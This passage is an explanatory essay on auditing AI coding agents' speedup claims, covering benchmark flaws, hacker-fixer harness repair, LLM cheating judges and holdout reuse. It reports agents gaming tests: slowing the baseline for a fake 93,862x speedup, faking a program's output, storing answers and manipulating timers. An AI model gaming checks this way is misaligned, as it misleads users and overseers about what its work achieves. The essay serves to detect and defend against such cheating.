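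Even a real speedup can come with a wrong explanation. Another iPhotron change was supposed to load pictures only when needed. It cut the running time from 2.60 to 2.28 seconds, but the program read 2.5 times as much data and used about a third more processor time. It seems to have gained speed by spreading the work over more threads rather than by doing less work. On a machine with no spare processor cores, it might run more slowly than before.

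Human programmers leave out performance figures about as often as agents do. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) looked at performance changes that came with some evidence of testing, and found that only 50.9 per cent of the agents' changes and 52.4 per cent of the humans' included a performance figure. Agents' poor reporting is therefore a problem mainly because they can make many more claims than people can check.

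A benchmark run by an agent may still be better than no benchmark. In Sehgal and colleagues' sample, 8 of the 14 changes that cited a benchmark were faster, compared with 12 of the 38 that relied on reasoning alone. The sample is too small to settle the question.

### Suites were never neutral

Benchmark suites may already have been unreliable before agents began optimising for them. ClickBench, a public benchmark for analytical databases, runs 43 queries on a table of about 100 million rows. For some databases, its harness starts a new process for every run of a query, although an analyst would often keep one session open. In *Lies, Damn Lies and Database Benchmarks*, Pechkurov kept five systems running between repeats and changed almost nothing else. The table shows their scores (lower is better).

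| System | Standard ClickBench | All systems kept running |
|---|---|---|
| DuckDB | 1.353 (1st) | 1.194 (1st) |
| Polars | 1.361 (2nd) | 1.485 (2nd) |
| DataFusion | 1.955 (3rd) | 2.084 (5th) |
| ClickHouse | 2.082 (4th) | 1.925 (4th) |
| Hyper | 3.609 (5th) | 1.803 (3rd) |

Hyper became about twice as fast because it no longer had to prepare from scratch for each run. DataFusion fell to last place although it had become slightly faster. Polars had stayed open in the standard version too, so its times didn't change. Its score still got worse because ClickBench compares each system with the fastest one on each query, and some of the others had sped up.

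Pechkurov works for QuestDB, which sells a database and has asked ClickBench to adopt a change that would help its product. That is a reason for caution, but not all his results favour his employer. In a second comparison, QuestDB led at first, but DuckDB rose from third place to first when he kept it running.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found comparable faults in benchmarks that measure AI agents' success at tasks instead of speed. One general-purpose agent appeared to trail a specialised rival by 13 percentage points on a set of customer-service tasks. The grader had scored only about half of the general-purpose agent's conversations and recorded the rest as failures. The gap closed when Liu graded the remaining conversations by the benchmark's own rule.

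These cases show that small differences in rank never meant much, and that a leaderboard can mislead even when nobody cheats. Agents make the problem worse because an arbitrary choice in a harness used to help whichever program happened to suit it, whereas an agent loop can try variations until it finds the choices that suit its own program. Agents can also produce larger errors. Restarting the databases worsened Hyper's result by a factor of about two, while Twinkle's stored answers produced a false gain of 25x.

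### Real gains and specialised software

Some agent-made code has proved useful in real programs. *Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites GPU kernels and keeps a varied collection of the best ones. The maintainers of SGLang and LMDeploy, two programs for running large language models, each merged one of the system's kernels.

The SGLang kernel was 4.78 times as fast as the old code in isolation. In tests of the whole program, response times fell in 23 of 24 settings, typically by about 0.5 per cent. That is roughly what one would expect if the old code took up 0.7 per cent of the total time:

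0.7% × (1 − 1/4.78) ≈ 0.55%

LMDeploy's kernel was 1.36 times as fast in isolation and let the whole program process 1.9 to 3.0 per cent more text per second. The overall gain is small but could save a lot of money for a company that runs thousands of GPUs.

These results are good evidence that agents can produce real improvements, because developers timed the complete programs and the SGLang change also came with new tests. But they don't restore the value of a suite score. Acceptance by maintainers alone would be weaker evidence. When Qi and colleagues reran 30 of the agents' performance fixes that maintainers had accepted, only 18 delivered the claimed improvement, and 14 of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that its tests didn't cover.

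Another objection is that specialised software may look overfitted on a public suite yet be exactly what one user needs. Luu once worked on the index of Microsoft's search engine Bing, which contained several compilers written for different parts of the system. Each part needed its own balance between compile time and the speed of the compiled code. Few engineers had the skill to write such specialised software, or an employer who would let them. Agents have made this work far cheaper, so a company might now reasonably want a regex engine built for its own searches.

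Such a company should measure the engine on those searches. If the engine gets faster on them, a poor score on rebar doesn't matter. But the result is weak evidence of how the engine would perform on anyone else's searches, so anyone who bases a claim on it should state what work the software was built to do.

### What a suite is still good for

A high score on a public suite no longer shows by itself that agent-tuned software is fast or that its makers are skilled. Cui and colleagues likewise concluded from PERFOPT-Bench that raw speedup is an unreliable measure. Suites remain useful when nobody has tried to raise the score, or when the result is bad.

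One such use is catching regressions, changes that accidentally make a program slower. A team can run the suite on each new version and compare its score with the previous version's. An agent has little reason to lower a score, so a sudden drop probably means the program has become slower or someone has removed a shortcut. The suite is less reliable here if an agent making the changes also has to keep the score up, since it could hide a general slowdown by adding a special case for the benchmark.

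Low scores can also show developers what to improve. Pechkurov says that ClickBench has repeatedly exposed queries that QuestDB ran more slowly than it should have, and he compares each discovery to a free bug report. Gaming raises scores, so it wouldn't make a low score less believable.

A suite can still compare programs that nobody has optimised against it, provided that the tasks resemble the user's work and the harness treats the programs alike. Releases that predate the suite may qualify, and so may current programs if the suite is new or private. It is harder to establish that agent-written software has not been optimised against a suite, because a model can learn about a public benchmark in training. Fulcrum found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had memorised an entire program that once held the image-training record, and that Fable 5 had memorised the program that replaced it. An agent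 may therefore write code suited to a public suite even if its owner has never mentioned the suite.

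## What an audit of an agent's speedup would have to check

Anyone who plans to rely on an agent's speedup needs better evidence than a benchmark suite score. An auditor can start with the checks that take less work and stop as soon as the claim fails one.

An invented example shows how the checks fit together. An agent has spent a month and 3,000 attempts on a JSON parser, a program that reads a common text format for data. The owner says the parser is 1.4 times as fast as an established one on a public suite of 40 files, and a company that reads a lot of JSON is thinking of switching to it.

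### Write down the exact claim

A claim such as "1.4 times as fast" should come with the details an auditor needs to check it. These include the versions of both programs, the machine and its settings, the inputs, when timing starts and stops, and how the separate speedups are combined into one number.

An audit would also have to check the use of resources other than time, such as memory. Zhang and colleagues found that 28 per cent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more GPU memory at their peak than PyTorch did. KernelBench's original scoring did not take memory use into account.

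If the owner and the auditor agree on the wording of the claim before testing, the owner can't change it after a bad result. Agreeing on the wording doesn't show whether the claim is true, and a precise claim can still be about something users don't need. In the example, they agree on a geometric mean speedup of 1.40x over the 40 files, on one core of a particular server, timed from when a file is in memory until its data is ready to use.

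### Rerun the code in a harness the agent couldn't edit

The auditor should take only the parser's source code, build it on a clean machine and time it with a separate harness, keeping the correct answers where the parser can't read them. This would catch FRE's changed interface and many altered timers.

An audit can miss faults in the auditor's own harness, especially if the tested code and the baseline run in the same process. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, published in June 2026, gives an example from KernelBench. Researchers had told an agent to cheat, and it noticed that it could raise its speedup by slowing the baseline. Its code searched memory for the PyTorch version of the task and made that version do pointless matrix multiplications before each timed call. The harness reported a speedup of 93,862x.

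In the example, the agent's harness checked that each file was valid text before starting the clock, but the old parser does that check as part of parsing. When the auditor includes that check in both parsers' times, the speedup falls from 1.40x to 1.32x.

### Have agents attack the harness first

An auditor can look for such faults before trusting a harness. For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told agents to pass the tests of 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. After more than 40,000 trials, they confirmed that agents could cheat on 331 of the tasks. Their dataset contains 3,632 successful cheats. In 2,243 of these, the agent's program passed the tests but did nothing useful, and in 236 the agent manipulated timers, counters or scores.

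One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents replaced the program that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines.

The hacker-fixer loop, which *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* introduced, tries to repair such weaknesses automatically. It gives language models three roles:

```
repeat up to 10 times:
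    hacker: try up to three times to pass without doing the task
    if every attempt fails: stop
    fixer: edit the harness to block the exploit
    solver: do the task honestly
    keep the edit only if the solver passes
```

The researchers added two features: the hacker can read the harness's source code, and a fix found on one task can spread to others that use the same code. A fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, played both the hacker and the fixer. The researchers then tested the repaired harnesses against stronger models.

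| Suite | Attacker | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, told about known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, told about known exploits | 50% | 39% |

The loop did better on KernelBench than on Terminal Bench largely because KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks share one harness, so a fix for one protects them all. Most Terminal Bench tasks have their own tests, so fixes don't transfer as easily. The researchers measured the KernelBench results on one task, a matrix multiplication, and every fix in its final harness came from work on other tasks. Without the two added features, the loop stopped after two rounds on this task and Opus 4.7's success rate stayed at 61 per cent.

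The zeros are less reassuring than they look. An attack on KernelBench counted as a success only if the harness reported a speedup of at least 12x, so a false speedup of 1.4x would have counted as a failed attack. The researchers also collected the attacks once and replayed them against each version of the harness, so the attackers could not adapt to the repairs. With 49 attacks by each model in the first two rows, zero successes are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent.

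A harness can also become too strict. To save time on KernelBench, the researchers used a fixed reference program as the solver. That program never called the standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that function. The final harness rejected every honest kernel in the test. After the researchers had a model relax the overly strict rules, the harness accepted 98 per cent of Gemini's honest attempts and 92 per cent of Opus's, and still blocked all the attacks.

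On Terminal Bench, where a language model was the solver, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76 to 65 per cent. Some of its tasks can't be secured. In one, the agent has to erase a file by overwriting it several times, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### Tune the baseline fairly

The established program should get the same compiler settings and processor features as the new one. Otherwise, the measured speedup may come only from that difference, like the speedups that disappeared when PyTorch used TF32.

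The choice of baseline still matters for recent results. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, an agent running on GPT-6 Sol beat PyTorch's default mode on 47 of KernelBench's 50 complete neural networks, using up to 100 rounds per task. In KernelBench-Verified, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch with TF32 on only 32 per cent of them. The newer agent had a better model and many more attempts, so some of the progress is surely real. But someone deciding whether to use its kernels would also want to know how they compare with PyTorch's compiler, which combines operations automatically.

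Choosing a fair baseline takes some judgement. If most users never change the default settings, a speedup over the defaults helps them, though telling them about the settings might help as much. The auditor in the example recompiles the old parser to use the processor's instructions for handling many bytes at once, which the new parser already uses. This makes the old parser 10 per cent faster, so the speedup falls to 1.20x (1.32 ÷ 1.10).

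### Check the outputs on fresh and awkward inputs

The auditor should next check whether the faster program still gives the right answers. They should test it on new, randomly generated inputs and on difficult ones, such as empty files, damaged text and very large numbers.

A model could anticipate a fixed set of hidden tests, a weakness that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their own tests. They suggest having a language model read each kernel, work out what the kernel assumes about its inputs and write a test that breaks the assumption. For the kernel that skipped ReLU, that test would use an array of the benchmark's size with some negative numbers.

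Random tests can miss rare faults. If 5,000 random files produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below 0.06 per cent, but a parser that reads millions of files a day could still fail on hundreds of them. In the example, two of 5,000 files produce errors because the new parser rounds some long decimals incorrectly. Fixing the rounding makes the parser 4 per cent slower, which leaves a speedup of 1.15x.

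### Compare the times with the hardware limit

This takes only a few minutes of arithmetic. It catches impossible times but misses a fake that reports a believable one.

The example parser appears to read one large file at 60 GB per second, but the file is too big for the processor's cache, and the server's memory can deliver only 20 GB per second to one core. The parser had stored the result of an earlier run and returned that instead. The old parser reads the file at 3 GB per second, so the stored result had counted as a 20x speedup. When the auditor prevents the reuse, the new parser is no faster than the old one on that file, and the overall speedup falls by a factor of 20^(1/40), or about 1.08, to 1.07x.

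### Alter the inputs without changing the work

Some shortcuts give correct answers in believable times. An auditor can expose them by changing an input in a way that should change the answer predictably but leave the running time about the same, then checking both. Software testers use the same idea, called metamorphic testing, to check programs whose correct output is hard to work out independently.

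For a regex engine, the auditor can swap letters in both the regex and the text. Suppose the auditor swaps h with r, o with i, l with d, m with w, and s with n. "Holmes" then becomes "Ridwen" throughout sherlock.txt, and the regex "Ridwen" should match exactly as many times as "Holmes" did. If the engine contains code written for the word "Holmes" or for the original text, it will probably slow down.

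The swap has to leave a regex's special symbols unchanged. In `\w+\s+Holmes\s+\w+`, a script that changed them would turn `\s` into `\n`, which matches only a line break. The count would then change for reasons unrelated to the engine.

Honest engines can slow down too. Some start by searching for whichever letter of the pattern is rarest in ordinary English, and a swap can make a rare letter common. The swaps above avoid most of this problem because they pair letters of similar frequency. The auditor can correct for what remains by running the baseline on the same altered input:

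R = (N′ / N) / (B′ / B)

R is (N′/N) / (B′/B), where N and N′ are the new program's times on the original and altered inputs, and B and B′ are the baseline's. If both programs slow down by the same factor, R is 1. If the new program's time rises from 10 to 25 ms while the baseline's stays at 14 ms, R is 2.5, and the auditor should find out why.

Reversing the text and the regex is a harsher test. Engines read from left to right, so some change in speed is normal. Reversal can also change which matches an engine finds when several overlap. A slowdown of a few per cent would mean little, but a hundredfold slowdown might indicate an algorithmic blow-up.

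The same method works for numerical code. Doubling every number in a matrix doubles its eigenvalues and leaves its eigenvectors unchanged, so an eigensolver that does the calculation should take the same time. A matrix scaled by a new amount for each run wouldn't match any fingerprint stored in Twinkle's leaderboard entry, so the entry would have had to do the calculation.

Zhang and colleagues could have timed the running-product kernel on altered inputs too, using numbers very close to 1 to measure how much of its speed came from products that quickly reached zero.

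Altered inputs don't expose code that is tuned to a benchmark's general shape. An engine that is fast only on long words in English prose will find "Ridwen" as quickly as "Holmes". The regex `(?s)^(.*)$` contains no letters to swap, so this check wouldn't expose FRE's instant answer either.

In the JSON example, the auditor replaces every field name with another of the same length. The old parser takes as long as before, but the new parser takes 3 per cent longer, so its speedup on the altered suite is 1.04x.

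### Test held-out workloads chosen by someone else

Held-out tests are the most direct check for overfitting, and they work best when future users choose them. The agent's owner may unconsciously pick inputs that suit the program, and an agent that writes its own held-out tests may repeat its misunderstandings of the original ones.

Even well-chosen tests can miss overfitting if they resemble the public suite too closely or were in the model's training data. They can also make useful specialised software look bad. Reporting results for each kind of work, as well as the average, helps.

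Three companies that might use the new parser supply 60 files from their own systems. The overall speedup is 1.03x. The new parser is 1.25 times as fast as the old one on 15 files that consist mostly of numbers, but slightly slower, at 0.97 times the old speed, on the other 45.

### Why held-out tests wear out

The owner might now give the agent these results, let it work for another week and ask for a second test on the same 60 files. If this continues, the agent will start to select changes that suit those files, even if it never sees them, because each reported score gives it a little information about the hidden tests.

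In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how quickly this can happen in a machine-learning contest. Their attacker has to guess thousands of hidden yes-or-no labels with no information about them. It submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than 50 per cent, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, about 500 random submissions should be enough to produce an answer that scores around 58 per cent on those labels but would still score 50 per cent on any others.

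They propose a simple rule for releasing scores:

```
if the new score beats the best published score by more than a set margin:
    publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin
otherwise:
    publish the old best score again
```

The Ladder hides small differences between submissions, which are mostly luck. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a margin of 0.01, the published score can improve only about 100 times, however many versions someone submits. Under an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can increase the error in proportion to the square root of the number of submissions, k. With the Ladder, the maximum error grows roughly with the cube root of log k. If k rises from 100 to 10,000, the error can grow tenfold under an ordinary leaderboard, while the maximum error with the Ladder grows by about 26 per cent.

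Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, have a different rule, called Thresholdout. It compares each version's average score on the visible tests with its average on the held-out tests:

```
if the two averages differ by less than a threshold plus random noise:
    report the visible average
otherwise:
    report the held-out average plus random noise
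    reduce the overfitting budget by 1
stop answering when the budget reaches 0
```

If a program does equally well on both sets, its developer learns only that the scores agree. The developer sees the held-out score, with noise added, only when the program has probably overfitted, and the budget limits how often that can happen. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of checks a developer can safely run against a held-out set grows exponentially with the set's size, as long as the number of overfitted versions stays below roughly the square of that size.

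Parallel agents make the problem harder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) extends the analysis of the Ladder to a participant with M accounts and finds that the number of tests needed grows in proportion to M. If someone runs ten agents under separate names, the held-out set could therefore need to be ten times as large.

These guarantees are hard to use for software speed because they assume that the tests are random samples of the work that matters, while performance suites usually contain a few dozen hand-picked workloads. Even with random sampling, Blum and Hardt's formula would require more than 5,000 workloads to guarantee an error below 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, after 100 submissions (with a margin of 0.1).

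Such a guarantee covers the worst case, and ordinary developers may overfit much less. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest, it ranked them almost the same way as the ordinary leaderboard, because the contestants had hardly overfitted. An agent that tries thousands of versions is more like the attacker Blum and Hardt considered than like those contestants.

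With only 60 files, the auditor should use them once and tell the owner as little as possible until the final report. A second audit would need new files.

### Repeat the measurements and count the attempts

The auditor should run the two programs alternately, so that a gradual change in the machine's temperature affects both, and should repeat the test on more than one machine. These steps catch lucky timings but not systematic errors, such as a harness that starts the clock too late in every run.

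Timing the final version again removes the luck that helped it win the agent's search, and none of the 3,000 attempts used the held-out files, so the held-out result doesn't need correcting for the number of attempts. But the auditor should ask whether the owner has submitted other parsers for testing. If 20 parsers are no faster than the baseline and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰).

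Thirty alternating runs on each of two machines give speedups between 1.02x and 1.04x on the companies' files, so the small gain is real, at least on these machines.

### Read the code, and don't rely on one LLM judge

Reading the code can show why a program is fast, which timing it cannot. Each problem Luu found in FRE took him only a minute or two. But a person may overlook a trick in thousands of lines of unfamiliar code, so an auditor will probably want a language model's help.

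Published error rates for such judges vary widely. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly cheap models on 5,021 examples from six datasets of honest and dishonest AI behaviour. The best model was right 93.4 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent of honest examples. The worst, GPT-5 Nano, wrongly flagged 35.3 per cent.

Even the better judges did worse on long records of agents using tools. On two datasets of such records, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and their detection rates were about 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets differ in several ways, so record length may not be the cause.

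How much cheating a judge catches also depends on what it can read. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for cheating in their command-line tasks, with its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest runs. It caught 82 per cent of the cheats when it could read the agents' reasoning, 62 per cent when the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of cheating, and 44 per cent when it saw only the commands and their output. An auditor who receives only the finished code may have even less evidence.

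These rates can produce more false accusations than correct ones. Suppose 40 of 1,000 submissions cheat. A judge that catches 44 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest work would flag about 18 cheats and 48 honest submissions, so nearly three-quarters of its accusations would be wrong. Someone has to check each accusation before a contestant loses a prize over it.

Judges did much better on *EvilGenie*, where they read short solutions to contest problems. On the problems with clear rules, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no confirmed cheats. But there were only 12 confirmed cheats. The human reviewers mostly read solutions that some detector had already flagged, so they could have overlooked cheats that every detector missed.

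An auditor can measure a judge's errors on a particular job by mixing known cheats into the code the judge reads, much as Roth and colleagues planted shortcuts for agents to find. This measures errors only on the kinds of cheating that someone thought to plant.

In the example, a language model flags a table of 12 field names in the parser. An engineer confirms that all 12 come from the public suite, which explains why the parser slowed down when the auditor changed the names. The engineer also finds a new routine for reading numbers. It contains nothing specific to the suite and accounts for the 1.25x result.

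### Publish the logs and the failures

The owner should publish the code, the harness, the agent's instructions and a record of every attempt, including failed ones. Readers can then test the code themselves, as outsiders did with Sakana's kernels. They can also see how many versions the agent tried and whether the owner reported only the most favourable test.

The harness should write the log automatically, because an agent's own account may leave out repeated runs, as the reports to Epoch AI did. Even then, the log won't include work that someone did outside the harness. Publishing the held-out files would help others repeat the test, but future agents could then optimise for them.

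The published result would be that the new parser is 1.03 times as fast as the old one overall on 60 files from three companies, but 1.25 times as fast on files of numbers and slightly slower on the rest. The company might keep its old parser and add the new routine for numbers to it.

### What an audit costs and who should pay

Most of an audit's cost is expert time. Suppose the parser audit takes three days and costs $3,000, and the company spends $1 million a year on servers that read JSON. The claimed speedup of 1.4x would save about $286,000 a year if it were real, whereas a speedup of 1.03x would save about $29,000. The audit is clearly worthwhile for this company. If a company spends only $5,000 a year on those servers, even a 1.4x speedup would save less than half the cost of the audit a year.

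A smaller user could stop after rerunning the code on a few of its own files, which may take an hour and would expose many false claims. Users are also best placed to run this test, since they know what work they need done.

The owner should also pay for the rest of the evidence, including a harness that others can run, a properly tuned baseline and complete logs. Luu points out that work generated in seconds can take other people "minutes to hours to understand". If readers have to do the checking, an owner loses little by publishing a careless claim. But letting the owner choose and pay the auditor creates the same conflict of interest as in the TPC's system. A contest organiser or an industry group could collect the fee and appoint the auditor instead.

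Shared harnesses are a good use of collective funding. The hacker-fixer loop took about 24 hours to work through KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks, and everyone who uses the repaired harness can benefit. Companies that rely on the same library could also jointly pay for new held-out workloads when the old ones are no longer useful as tests.
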